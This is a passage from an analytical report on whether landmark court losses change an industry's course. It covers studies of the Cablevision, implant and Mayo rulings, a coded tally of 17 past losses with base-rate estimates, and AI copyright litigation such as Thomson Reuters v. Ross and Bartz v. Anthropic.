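In March 2007, a trial judge ruled against the cable company Cablevision's remote storage of recordings. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, overturned that ruling on August 4, 2008, in the decision that Aereo relied on. Technology lawyers saw the reversal as good news for cloud computing, since cloud companies also store customers' files, some of them copyrighted.

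Josh Lerner, a Harvard professor who studies venture capital, and Greg Rafert of the consultancy Analysis Group tested whether investors agreed. For their 2015 paper, *Lost in the Clouds*, they collected data on venture investments in 243 cloud companies. They compared the United States with the European Union, where the ruling had no legal force, over the ten quarters before the decision and the ten quarters from the decision to the end of 2010.

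| | Before the ruling | After the ruling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud funding per quarter | $131.0 million | $184.7 million | +$53.7 million (41%) |
| EU cloud funding per quarter | $7.0 million | $8.9 million | +$1.9 million (27%) |
| Cloud's share of US venture funding for information technology | 3.2% | 6.3% | +3.2 points |
| Cloud's share of EU venture funding for information technology | 1.2% | 1.8% | +0.6 points |

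The formula gives (184.7 − 131.0) − (8.9 − 7.0) = $51.8 million a quarter, or $518 million over ten quarters. But the European market was about a twentieth the size of the American one, so subtracting its change in dollars makes almost no difference. If US funding had grown at Europe's rate of 27%, it would have reached about $167 million a quarter. By that estimate, the ruling added only $18 million a quarter, or about $180 million in total.

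Lerner and Rafert preferred to measure cloud's share of all venture funding for information technology, because the total swings widely from year to year. The American share rose 2.6 percentage points more than the European share, a difference they valued at about $730 million. Controlling for economic growth and broadband access barely changed the figure. Other versions of the calculation gave estimates of up to $1.3 billion.

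These estimates are larger than the whole increase in US cloud funding, which was about $540 million over the ten quarters, so they can be right only if funding would have fallen without the ruling. If the ruling added $1.3 billion, funding would otherwise have dropped to less than half its earlier level.

Dividing the dollar figures by the shares suggests that total US venture funding for information technology shrank by about 30%, which is plausible because the bank Lehman Brothers failed six weeks after the ruling and the financial crisis followed. This decline accounts for roughly half of the doubling in cloud's share. Investors may have kept funding cloud companies during the crisis because renting computers saves customers money, in which case cloud's share would have risen even without the ruling.

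The comparison with Europe should remove that effect, since Europe had the crisis too. But Europe had so little cloud funding that one deal could change the result. EU cloud funding averaged $7 million a quarter before the ruling, and a typical first round of venture funding was $6 million to $13 million.

The results of some of the study's other checks are harder to explain by the crisis. Funding rose relative to Europe for companies that rent out storage and computing power, whose customers might store copyrighted files. Companies that sell finished software online had little reason to care about the ruling, and their gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect was also stronger in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, where the decision was binding. Some of that gain may have come from companies choosing to locate in those states, as Aereo did in New York.

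Lerner and Rafert made the same comparison for internet companies in general, which the ruling should not have affected. Those companies' share of funding rose by 8.5 points less in the United States than in Europe. This supports the idea that something special happened in cloud computing, but it also shows that the two markets could diverge for unrelated reasons by three times the supposed effect of the ruling.

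The economics blog post *How does copyright law affect investment?* (2012) pointed out that the American gain did not appear immediately. Lerner and Rafert answer that raising venture capital takes six to twelve months and that companies wait about 20 months between rounds. This is reasonable, but a longer delay leaves more room for other causes. The study covers 20 quarters in two regions, which gives 40 data points but only one ruling. Anything else that favored American cloud companies over European ones after mid-2008 would produce the same pattern.

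The financial crisis could not have distorted the study's share-price results as much, because they cover two days in August 2008, before Lehman failed. Shares in 25 American companies with cloud businesses rose by 1.2% to 1.4% more than expected, and 18 of the 25 gained. After Cablevision's loss in 2007, a similar group fell by about 0.5%, a result barely distinguishable from chance. Lerner and Rafert think the 2007 ruling merely confirmed what most people already believed about copyright law.

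Technology companies had an interest in the finding, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members included Google and Microsoft, paid for the first version, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Found To Boost Cloud Computing Investment* (2011). The funding does not make the result wrong, and the later version reports many alternative calculations. But simple, defensible choices of method give estimates from $180 million to $1.3 billion, so it matters who chose which figure to publicise. The ruling probably did raise investment in cloud start-ups, but the size of the increase is uncertain by a factor of several.

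French and German courts ruled the other way. Wizzgo, which launched an online video recorder in France in May 2008, lost in court to a group of television channels that November. The court ordered it to pay more than €440,000, and both Wizzgo and its French competitors stopped their services. German trial courts ruled against two similar companies, Shift.tv and Save.tv, in 2006 and 2007. Both kept operating during years of appeals, but the courts still allowed broadcasters to block them by refusing a licence.

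Lerner and Rafert estimate that the French ruling reduced cloud investment by about $16 million over two years, and the German rulings by about $3 million. These sums are tiny. Neither country had any venture funding for cloud companies in the period just before its ruling, so the "reduction" means only that investment grew more slowly than elsewhere in the EU.

The estimated size of this effect also depends on the method. An earlier version of *Lost in the Clouds*, by Borek, Christensen, Lerner, Rafert and colleagues, put the combined French and German loss at $87 million, more than four times the later figure.

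### Medical implants

Lawsuits can deter suppliers even when the defendant wins. Patients and their spouses filed 651 suits against DuPont over the polymer in Vitek's jaw implants. DuPont won every case that reached trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant contained five cents' worth of DuPont's polymer, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to serve implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

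This is why Galasso and Luo could study the effect of liability on companies that nobody was suing. They used software to identify implant patents by words such as "stent" and "implantable". Then, for the years 1985 to 1995, they compared narrow patent categories made up mostly of implants with other medical device categories.

If implant categories had kept pace with the others after 1990, each would have produced an average of 1.54 patents a year. They averaged 0.56 fewer, which is the 36% fall. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. The gap grew as more suppliers withdrew, and by 1995 it was about four times as wide as in 1990.

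Some companies may have moved researchers from implants to other devices, which would reduce implant patents and increase patents for other devices. When Galasso and Luo removed every company that patented in both, the gap shrank from 0.56 to 0.46 patents, so switching could explain at most about a sixth of it. Patients might also have lost confidence in implants, but hospital records show no significant drop in implant operations relative to other procedures. American companies' patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which sold to the same patients but had other suppliers.

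Patents are an imperfect measure of what reaches patients, so Galasso and Luo also counted applications for medical device approval at the US Food and Drug Administration. In their preferred estimate, implant applications fell by about half relative to applications for other devices. This estimate is much less precise than the patent figure and is statistically compatible with it. Suppliers' own research on polymers did not decline.

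The main weakness is the explanation for the measured fall. Much of the evidence that suppliers caused it comes from industry reports and testimony to Congress, and implant makers were then asking Congress for a law to protect their suppliers. Two earlier large studies, one by Galasso and Luo, found that higher liability increases research and patenting on average, as companies look for safer designs. Galasso and Luo's later study found no slowdown in patenting among device companies fighting injury suits. Losing a supplier may therefore hurt invention more than being sued.

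Galasso and Luo estimate the value of the lost implants to patients, hospitals and manufacturers at $4.1 billion to $11.9 billion a year. They warn that this estimate does not fully account for injuries avoided because fewer unsafe devices reached the market.

### Diagnostic tests after Mayo

In *Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a patent on adjusting the dose of a drug for autoimmune disease according to the level of a chemical in the patient's blood. The Court held that the link between that level and the right dose was a law of nature, which nobody can patent, and that the remaining steps were routine. Most diagnostic tests work in a similar way, so the ruling removed patent protection from much of the field.

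Venture funding for diagnostics kept growing after *Mayo*, Duan (2022) notes in *Patent Eligibility And Diagnostic Testing*, although critics had predicted that investors would leave. It grew more slowly than funding for other industries, and one estimate based on that comparison puts the shortfall at nearly $9.3 billion over four years. Those years were a boom for venture capital, especially in software, so an industry that kept growing at its old rate would still look as if it had lost billions.

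Other evidence is mixed. Duan cites a survey in which venture investors reported being less willing to invest, particularly in drugs, biotechnology and medical devices, but also researchers who found weak or no links between patent eligibility and investment. After a related 2013 ruling on gene patents, total investment did not change, but start-ups cut back while established companies moved into new medical fields. Chien, Clark and Rai (2025), who examined patent applications and grants from 2010 to 2019, still described the evidence on *Mayo* as thin.

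Duan objects that these studies count the wrong thing. A company that sells a test kit usually needs federal approval, which costs millions of dollars, so it needs investors. A laboratory that develops a test for its own use faces lighter rules and seldom raises venture capital.

Based on a count of tests in a federal registry, the number of genetic tests grew at least sevenfold between 2013 and 2022. Laboratories had developed more than 500 tests for every commercial one. *Mayo* may even have helped the laboratories, since they no longer needed to worry about infringing other people's diagnostic patents.

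Duan's count also overstates the early growth in testing. The registry opened in 2012 and listing is voluntary, so some of that growth came from laboratories registering tests they already offered. Most of the growth must still be real, because officials had estimated in 2011 that about 9,400 tests existed, and the registry's website listed about 74,000 in 2022. But Duan had no comparison group, and DNA sequencing became much cheaper over the period, so his figures show that testing flourished after *Mayo* but not whether it would have grown faster with patents.

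### AI rulings

Economists do not appear to have published an event study of any AI copyright ruling, and the first few rulings would be hard to study this way. The decision against Ross came on February 11, 2025. Alsup's ruling on Anthropic and Chhabria's on Meta came on June 23 and June 25, 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. The effects of two rulings so close together are hard to separate in share prices, especially since Alsup ruled partly for and partly against Anthropic. Neither Ross nor Anthropic was publicly traded at the time.

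Meta's shares are publicly traded, but the company is so large that ordinary price moves hide the effect of most legal news. It was worth roughly $1.8 trillion in June 2025, so an ordinary one-day move of 1% represents $18 billion, twelve times what Anthropic later agreed to pay over its pirated books.

The nearest equivalent, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), examines 29 model releases by leading developers. Stocks that had recently moved most closely with AI use outperformed those with the weakest connection by about 1.1% in the three days around a release. A similar comparison could test how rulings affect the wider market, but it would need many more than three rulings.

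### Large effects in small fields

The cloud and implant studies both found changes that probably exceed 10% and lasted longer than a year, but each study covers only part of an industry. Even if all of the $1.3 billion in the highest Cablevision estimate was new money, it was less than 5% of US venture funding for information technology over those ten quarters. Investors may have otherwise put some of it into start-ups in other fields. Implants made up about a fifth of medical device patents, so a 36% fall in implant patents is roughly 7% of all device patents. Neither change would pass this report's test for an industry shift if the industry is all of information technology or all of medical devices.

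The rulings helped some companies and hurt others. The Second Circuit's decision brought money to cloud start-ups but weakened broadcasters' control over their programmes. *Mayo* hurt start-ups that relied on patents but removed an obstacle for laboratories. A win for AI developers could likewise attract investment, so counting only the losses will give a wrong estimate of the courts' net effect.

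These studies are also better at finding effects in small fields, because a difference-in-differences study needs a comparison group that the ruling did not affect. If a ruling reduced investment equally everywhere, the measured effect would be zero. Most leading AI developers have trained on copyrighted work without permission, so a Supreme Court decision against that practice would leave few comparable American companies unaffected.

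## How often does a landmark loss change an industry's course?

Economists have isolated the effect of a single ruling only in a few small fields, so forecasts for other industries need a cruder method. One option is reference-class forecasting. A forecaster gathers past cases similar to the new one, works out how often the outcome in question occurred, and starts from that share, the base rate, before considering what makes the new case special. The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people who look only at the details of their own case tend to be too optimistic about it.

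Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Napster's defeat was a copyright loss, a loss by a start-up and an injunction before trial, and each of those classes has its own base rate. The method has no rule for choosing among them. Because the tally below is original to this reference, its counting rules are stated and the count is repeated under different ones.

### Which losses count

The tally includes losses from 2021 or earlier that lawyers, journalists or the parties treated at the time as deciding the legal position of a whole industry. The cutoff leaves at least five years to see what followed. Losses that a higher court later reversed are included because forecasters can't know on the day of a ruling whether it will survive an appeal.

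Each loss gets a yes, a no or a "disputed" on three questions:

- **Firm effect:** did the loser close, go bankrupt, lose its independence or give up its main business, chiefly because of the loss?
- **Product effect:** did the design, price or availability of the disputed kind of product change, whoever sold it?
- **Industry shift:** did investment or output depart from its trend by at least a tenth for at least a year, with no better explanation than the ruling?

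"Disputed" means there is serious evidence on both sides. The industry is whatever people said was at stake when the court ruled, so for Napster it is digital music, and for Aereo it is online television and cloud storage.

These rules exclude some well-known episodes. They exclude light aircraft, whooping cough vaccines and medical implants because no single landmark loss set off those industries' troubles. They also exclude Cablevision's 2007 defeat, because it seems to have changed investors' beliefs little, and *eBay v. MercExchange*, because it affected patent owners in every industry at once.

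### Video recorders, music lockers and instant cameras

In October 1981 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Sony was liable when people used its Betamax recorder to tape television programmes. The film studio Universal had brought the suit to outlaw the technology or force a major redesign, according to Samuelson. Sony's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that Universal had immediately sued some 50 more suppliers, and that more than five million owners were now at the mercy of copyright holders.

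Buyers took little notice of the ruling. Annual sales of video recorders had already grown from 30,000 in 1976 to 1.4 million in 1981, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Betamax Case*, which says the ruling would have been impossible to enforce had it stood. The Supreme Court reversed it in 1984 by five votes to four, before any injunction took effect, so the loss never restricted anyone. The University of Michigan's *History of Video Technology* gives sales of 7.6 million around the time of the reversal, though it doesn't date the figure.

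Its court loss did hurt MP3.com. The company had copied thousands of CDs onto its servers so that customers who showed they owned a disc could stream it from any computer. In April 2000 a federal judge in New York ruled that this was infringement. Arnold & Porter, the record labels' law firm, announced the win in *Record Companies Win Summary Judgment in Closely-Watched Internet Copyright Case* (2000). Four of the five major labels settled, and the fifth, Universal Music, went to trial and received $53.4 million.

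MP3.com then had licences from all five labels, as Streaming Media's *MP3.com to Pay $53.4 million to UMG* reported, but the service it restored was incomplete. On some albums, only three or four songs out of ten would play, according to an insider's account published by O'Reilly. Eight months after the defeat, Universal's parent company agreed to buy MP3.com, according to Pinsent Masons. MP3.com's founder started MP3tunes, another online music storage service, in 2005. A label sued that company too, and a jury awarded damages against it in 2014 (Fortune, 2016).

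Kodak's loss was far more expensive, but it came late in the product's life. Kodak had entered instant photography in 1976, ending Polaroid's 28-year monopoly. In 1985 a federal judge in Boston found that Kodak had infringed seven Polaroid patents. A newspaper report reproduced in Mass Moments' *Judge Rules for Polaroid in Patent Suit* called the decision a landmark and quoted an analyst who expected damages of $30 million to $40 million. Kodak eventually had to pay $925 million including interest, according to Toronto Metropolitan University Libraries' *Kodak versus Polaroid* (2013). It also had to compensate customers who could no longer buy film for their cameras.

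Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that instant photography made up only about 3% of Kodak's sales (*Kodak to Appeal Ban on Its Instant Cameras, Film*). The market was also shrinking before any court had ruled. *The Hammer Falls Harder*, a book chapter on the case, reports that Kodak and Polaroid sold 8.2 million instant cameras in 1978 and 3.1 million in 1984, which works out to a fall of about 15% a year. Polaroid's victory did not stop the decline. *Epilogue*, a chapter on what came afterwards, attributes the decline to cheaper 35-millimetre cameras, the spread of one-hour photo shops from 1,000 to 14,000 during the 1980s, and later digital photography.

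### The BlackBerry, Microsoft and data transfers

Research In Motion (RIM) could have ended its patent dispute with NTP cheaply. NTP, a small company that held patents on wireless email, offered to sell them for about $50 million, according to a talk by its lawyer Kevin Anderson reported in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Blackberry Lawsuit Leads to Big Bucks for Small-Time Company*, but RIM did not respond. A jury then awarded NTP $23.1 million plus a royalty on future sales, and the judge ordered RIM to stop selling the BlackBerry in the United States. He suspended that order during the appeal, according to IEEE Spectrum's *RIM v. NTP, Yet Again*.

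While the order was on hold, the number of BlackBerry users grew from 300,000 to 4 million. This made the threatened shutdown much more costly, and RIM paid $612.5 million to settle, about twelve times NTP's earlier price. The loss slowed the company a little. RIM said the litigation had reduced new sign-ups, but its shares rose 14% on news of the settlement, according to BetaNews' *RIM to Settle with NTP for $612.5 Million* (2006).

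In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered the break-up of Microsoft for abusing its monopoly. Bill Gates called the decision the "most massive attempt at government regulation of the technology industry ever" (PBS, 2000). A year later the appeals court unanimously threw out the order, partly because Jackson had disparaged the company to journalists (PBS, 2001), but it left his findings about Microsoft's monopoly in place (Galli, 2001). Microsoft later accepted limits on its conduct. Some people think these limits made it more cautious and left room for Google, which is plausible but hard to test. Investment in technology collapsed after the ruling, but the bursting of the dot-com bubble explains that much better.

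The most recent loss in the tally is *Schrems II*, in which the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield on July 16, 2020. The agreement let American companies bring Europeans' personal data to the United States if they certified that they followed its rules, and about 5,300 companies had signed up by the time of the ruling. Bruegel's *New challenges to transfers of personal data from the EU* called the judgment a "bombshell" that might block transfers altogether. ITIF's *‘Schrems II’* (2020) warned that the stakes for trade and innovation were enormous.

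Most companies could fall back on standard contractual clauses, a European Commission template that many already used, though the paperwork is a heavier burden for small firms. A replacement agreement followed in 2023. American exports of digital services to Europe were $204.2 billion in 2017, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and $361 billion in 2024, according to AmCham's *The Transatlantic Economy 2026*. If the two figures use the same definition, exports grew about 8.5% a year. Some of that growth probably reflects tax changes that led American companies to move intellectual property from Ireland back to the United States, which increased royalty payments from Ireland.

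*Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023) offers a better clue. It estimates that digital trade was 6% to 14% higher between the EU and countries whose data protection the EU had formally accepted, and the agreements with the United States drove most of the result. The published version, *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (2026), narrows this to 7% to 9%. If losing an agreement undoes the gain, trade would end up 7% to 8% lower than otherwise, just short of an industry shift, though the top of the older range would have counted as one. This is an extrapolation, because the data stop in 2018.

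### The tally

The Texaco entry is a 1994 copyright case that the oil company lost because its scientists had photocopied journal articles. The Myriad entry is the 2013 Supreme Court ruling on gene patents held by Myriad, a testing company.

| Loss | Field | Firm effect | Product effect | Industry shift | Main reason for the coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Borel* asbestos ruling (1973) | Injury | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Use fell 98% by 2000, but regulation tightened too |
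| Wyeth polio vaccine award (1974) | Injury | No | Disputed | No | Makers left the vaccine business mostly a decade later |
| Sony Betamax (1981) | Copyright | No | No | No | Sales kept soaring |
| Polaroid v. Kodak (1985) | Patent | Disputed | Yes | No | The market was already collapsing |
| *Cipollone* smoking verdict (1988) | Injury | No | No | No | An appeals court overturned the award |
| Texaco photocopying (1994) | Copyright | No | Yes | No | Companies bought copying licences |
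| Tobacco settlement (1998) | Injury | No | Yes | Disputed | Prices jumped and sales fell by about a tenth |
| MP3.com (2000) | Copyright | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Funding dried up, but so did all internet funding |
| Microsoft break-up order (2000) | Antitrust | Disputed | Disputed | No | The order never took effect |
| *Engle* smoking verdict (2000) | Injury | No | No | No | An appeals court overturned the award |
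| Napster (2001) | Copyright | Yes | Yes | Disputed | As for MP3.com |
| NTP v. RIM (2002) | Patent | No | No | No | BlackBerry use grew thirteenfold |
| Grokster (2005) | Copyright | Yes | Yes | No | Digital music sales and media investment grew |
| *Mayo* diagnostics ruling (2012) | Patent | No | Disputed | Disputed | Funding grew, but more slowly than elsewhere |
| Myriad gene patents (2013) | Patent | No | Yes | No | Total investment did not change |
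| Aereo (2014) | Copyright | Yes | Yes | No | Cloud revenue and licensed streaming kept growing |
| *Schrems II* (2020) | Privacy | No | Yes | No | Trade kept growing, with a probable small loss |

None of the 17 losses clearly changed its industry's course. Twelve did not, and five are disputed. Product effects are much more common, with nine clear cases and four disputed ones. Four of the losing companies closed or lost their independence because of the ruling, and all four were young companies with one main product that lost copyright cases. Three more company outcomes are disputed.

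The tobacco settlement is the hardest case to classify. Cigarette sales were 14% below their 1998 level by 2002, but they were already falling before the settlement, so they may have been more or less than 10% below the earlier trend.

### From a count to a probability

The chance of a shift could be above zero even though none of the 17 losses led to one. Laplace's rule for small samples estimates the chance by adding two imaginary cases, one with a shift and one without. For k shifts in n losses, the estimate is (k + 1) / (n + 2). The rule follows from assuming, before seeing any data, that every rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

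The estimate ranges from 1/19 (about 5%) if none of the five disputed cases counts as a real shift to 6/19 (about 32%) if all of them do. The true rate is probably nearer the lower figure, because each disputed case has a strong competing explanation, such as the dot-com crash or new safety rules. If each has a one-in-three chance of being a real shift, the estimate is about 14%.

| Losses counted | Number | Disputed = no | Disputed = one third | Disputed = yes |
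|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 5% | 14% | 32% |
| Copyright only | 6 | 13% | 21% | 38% |
| Injury only | 5 | 14% | 24% | 43% |
| Napster and MP3.com merged | 16 | 6% | 13% | 28% |
| Only losses that no higher court undid | 13 | 7% | 18% | 40% |

The copyright and injury figures look higher mainly because those groups are small. With only five or six cases, the two imaginary ones pull the estimate strongly towards 50%. The tally is not good evidence that the two kinds of case differ.

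Losses had more effect when they survived appeal. Higher courts undid four of the 17: the Betamax ruling, the Microsoft order and two of the tobacco verdicts. None of the four had a clear effect on the firm, the product or the industry. Of the 13 that stood, nine changed the product.

Before any evidence comes in, Laplace's rule puts the chance of a shift at 50%, which is far too high for something this rare. In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson found severe problems with using the rule to forecast the arrival of human-level AI. He replaced it with a family of similar rules whose starting point comes from common sense and other reference classes. Here, starting from one shift in ten imaginary cases instead of one in two lowers the estimate from 14% to 10%, and the range from 5–32% to 4–22%. The choice of starting point therefore matters, but less than the treatment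 of the disputed cases.

### What happened after wins

Industries also change course after their companies win. The obvious wins to compare with the losses are the Supreme Court's reversal in the Betamax case in 1984, Cablevision's win in 2008, the video site Veoh's in 2009, Google's in the Google Books case in 2013, and Google's over Oracle in 2021 in a dispute about copied software code.

Universal Music sued the video-sharing site Veoh because some of the videos its users uploaded contained Universal's songs. In September 2009 a federal judge threw out the suit, because US law protects sites that remove infringing material when its owners complain. Five months later Veoh filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Dmitry Shapiro, blamed the economy and the distraction of the legal battles, according to *Web video site Veoh filing for bankruptcy protection* (2010). Xconomy's *After Pulling Plug,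 Veoh Networks’ Dmitry Shapiro Says Litigation “Choked Off Our Oxygen”* (2010) reported that the company had already cut back sharply to save cash for legal fees. The appeals court upheld Veoh's victory in March 2013, three years after the company shut down, in a ruling summarised in Orrick's *The Ninth Circuit Clarifies Safe Harbor Rules in Veoh Victory* (2013).

Veoh won in 2009 and still went bankrupt. If it had lost, the bankruptcy would look like a clear firm effect. Google Books also shrank after a win. Of the five wins, only Cablevision's was followed by a disputed industry shift, an increase in cloud investment. One in five is close to the rate for losses, five in 17. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that some of the changes that followed losses would have happened anyway.

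### What could be wrong with the number

The cases that reach a ruling are not typical of all disputes. George Priest and Benjamin Klein made this point in a famous 1984 article, and Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, find that later evidence largely supports it. In Priest and Klein's model, a case goes to trial only if

P(plaintiff) − P(defendant) > (C − S) / J

The two terms on the left are each side's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning. C is the total cost of a trial, S the total cost of settling, and J the sum at stake. Suppose a trial costs $3 million, settling costs $1 million and the claim is worth $10 million. The case then goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 20 percentage points above the defendant's.

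Gaps that large mostly arise in close cases. If the plaintiff thinks the facts fall exactly on the legal line, it puts its chance of winning at 50%. A defendant who reads the facts slightly more in its own favour might put the plaintiff's chance at 16%, and they go to trial. In a clearly weak case, the same difference in readings gives estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, so they settle.

Court losses therefore come mostly from cases that could have gone either way. Companies in an industry that is plainly breaking the law tend to settle or change their products early, so the damage never appears in a list of landmark rulings. The model also predicts that a defendant with more to lose than the plaintiff stands to gain will settle the cases it expects to lose. Klerman and Lee say that tests have partly confirmed this. A suit that threatens a whole industry puts the defendant in that position, so the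 tally probably misses some of the most dangerous suits.

It is uncertain how much selection effects matter. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) found that settlements in New York were very similar in size to court awards, which could mean that selection effects are small, but it also shows that models with selection can explain the same data. *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990) compared published and unpublished employment discrimination cases and warns against drawing broad conclusions from the small fraction that reach an appeals court.

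As a rough check, if we add light aircraft, whooping cough vaccines and implants to the tally as single losses that definitely changed their industries, the middle estimate rises from 14% to 26%. That is a generous upper figure, because the changes in light aircraft and vaccines also had other causes, and none of the three industries had one decisive ruling.

Choosing losses by fame biases the base rate in both directions. Lawyers who win a case tend to call it important, and executives who lose one tend to warn of disaster. This puts losses on the list that were never likely to matter much, which lowers the rate. Hindsight raises it. *Borel* owes much of its reputation to the hundreds of thousands of asbestos claims that came later, and it may not have looked like a turning point for the industry in 1973. The same may be true of the Wyeth award. Without these two cases, the list has 15 losses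 with four disputed shifts, and the middle estimate is still about 14%.

An industry's earlier direction can also mislead someone coding these cases. Instant cameras were already in steep decline when Kodak lost, and a hasty reader might wrongly attribute the rest of the decline to the ruling. Conversely, video recorder sales were growing so quickly that a 10% loss would have been very hard to see, so "no" in that row means only that no shift was visible.

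Napster, MP3.com and Grokster also fought over the same market within five years, and the industry's investors responded to all of them. Merging the first two barely changes the estimate, but the 17 losses are not 17 independent tests. Long disputes make the problem worse, because attributing a change to one ruling over many years is largely guesswork. Davies and Naydonov, two lawyers at White & Case, note in *Tracking The Slow Movement Of AI Copyright Cases* (2024) that Google's fight with Oracle took eleven years and that the main smartphone patent disputes took about as long.

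Another coder could reasonably reach different answers. Whoever assigned the codes above already knew the outcomes, and two people coding independently would be a better test. With a 5% threshold, the tobacco settlement and *Schrems II* would probably count as clear shifts. The definition of the industry matters even more. If Aereo's industry is defined as the rental of tiny television antennas, its output fell by 100% and the ruling clearly changed its course, but the question is then only whether the ruling closed Aereo.

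## What has followed the court losses of AI companies so far?

The first American ruling on whether fair use covers AI training came in February 2025, so the AI losses are too recent to include in the tally of earlier landmark losses. But companies and trade groups predicted ruin in some of these cases, and we can compare those predictions with what happened next.

AI companies have won about as often as they have lost, and a single lawsuit can contain both a win and a loss.

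| Dispute | Position in early December 2026 | Result for the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Appeals court rejected fair use; Ross wants a rehearing | Loss |
| Bartz v. Anthropic, over training | Trial judge accepted fair use | Win |
| Bartz v. Anthropic, over pirated copies | $1.5 billion settlement with final approval | Loss |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Trial judge accepted fair use | Win |
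| GEMA v. OpenAI, in Germany | Trial court found infringement | Loss |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | Appeals court threw out the injunction | Win |
| Anthropic v. the Pentagon | Two courts reached opposite results | Split |
| Families v. Character.AI | Settlements, then bankruptcy | Loss without a verdict |
| Music publishers v. Anthropic | No decision on the main claims | Pending |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | No decision on fair use | Pending |
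| California v. OpenAI | Filed in November 2026 | Pending |

### Ross: a ruling against a company that had closed

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence after a competition to build something with IBM's Watson system. They wanted to let lawyers ask legal questions in ordinary English. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explains in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that their search engine had access to about ten million court opinions, which anyone is free to copy. It answered each question with passages from those opinions and wrote nothing of its own.

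The program needed examples to learn which passages answered which questions. Ross hired a company, LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors add to opinions in the Westlaw database. Ross then advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

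Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross shut down its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The case continued for years after the shutdown.

In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the dispute between Thomson Reuters and Ross for a jury, but on February 11, 2025 he partly changed his mind. Thomson Reuters claimed that Ross had infringed its copyright in 21,787 headnotes. The ABA Journal reported that Bibas found infringement of 2,243, about a tenth, and sent the rest to trial. He started from 2,830 headnotes that Ross's own expert had picked out because the memo questions closely resembled them and differed from the judicial opinions. He kept those where no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

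He also rejected Ross's fair use defence, mainly because Ross used the headnotes commercially and meant to compete with Westlaw. This was the first US court ruling on fair use and AI training data, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*.

Ross appealed, and at the oral argument in June 2026 its lawyer told the judges that Bibas's ruling called into question "the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit, 2026). The court upheld the ruling on September 29. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She found that the headnotes were creative enough to be copyrighted, and that Ross had used them for a purpose very similar to their owner's, in order to compete with it.

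The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Delaware is important because many American companies incorporate there, and plaintiffs can generally sue a company where it is incorporated. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, lists Delaware as the company's state of incorporation. Copyright owners could therefore sue a chatbot developer there in the hope of using *Ross*. The developer could ask to move the case, and would argue that a chatbot does not compete with a novel in the way Ross competed with Westlaw.

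The ruling may not stand as written. Ross asked for until November 3 to seek a rehearing by the full court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). Ross then argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

Like Veoh, Ross failed because of the cost of a lawsuit, not because of a ruling. Investors in bigger AI companies do not seem to have been frightened by the February 2025 ruling. Anthropic announced a $3.5 billion funding round within three weeks of it, and OpenAI announced one of up to $40 billion within seven. Negotiations for both had probably started before the ruling, so the deals show only that it did not make these investors back out.

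### Anthropic: a win on training and a bill for piracy

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024 for using their books to train its Claude models. Anthropic had bought and scanned some books but had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from two websites. On June 23, 2025, Judge Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative", according to Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025).

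Alsup treated the pirated copies differently because Anthropic kept them as a permanent library, even after deciding never to train on some of them again, according to passages reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025). He sent that part of the case to a jury, which would decide how much Anthropic owed.

In July 2025, Alsup certified a class action that let three writers sue Anthropic on behalf of hundreds of thousands of other copyright owners. With only a few books each, the three could not have threatened a large company on their own. Anthropic had taken about five million books from one site and two million from another, according to JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025). At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work, damages for seven million books would be $1.05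 trillion. Anthropic argued that damages on this scale were a reason not to allow a class action, but Alsup disagreed.

Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification before the trial scheduled for December. The company was losing money, and it told the court that it might be unable to post the bond needed to appeal a verdict. It called this a "death-knell" situation that put it under huge pressure to settle, Law360 reported. Trade groups warned that the lawsuit could "financially ruin" the entire AI industry, according to beSpacific's *AI industry horrified to face largest copyright class action ever certified*.

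This was the closest any AI case has come to the kind of ruling Ball feared. The Ninth Circuit never ruled on Anthropic's request, because the two sides agreed to settle in August.

### What Anthropic could have owed

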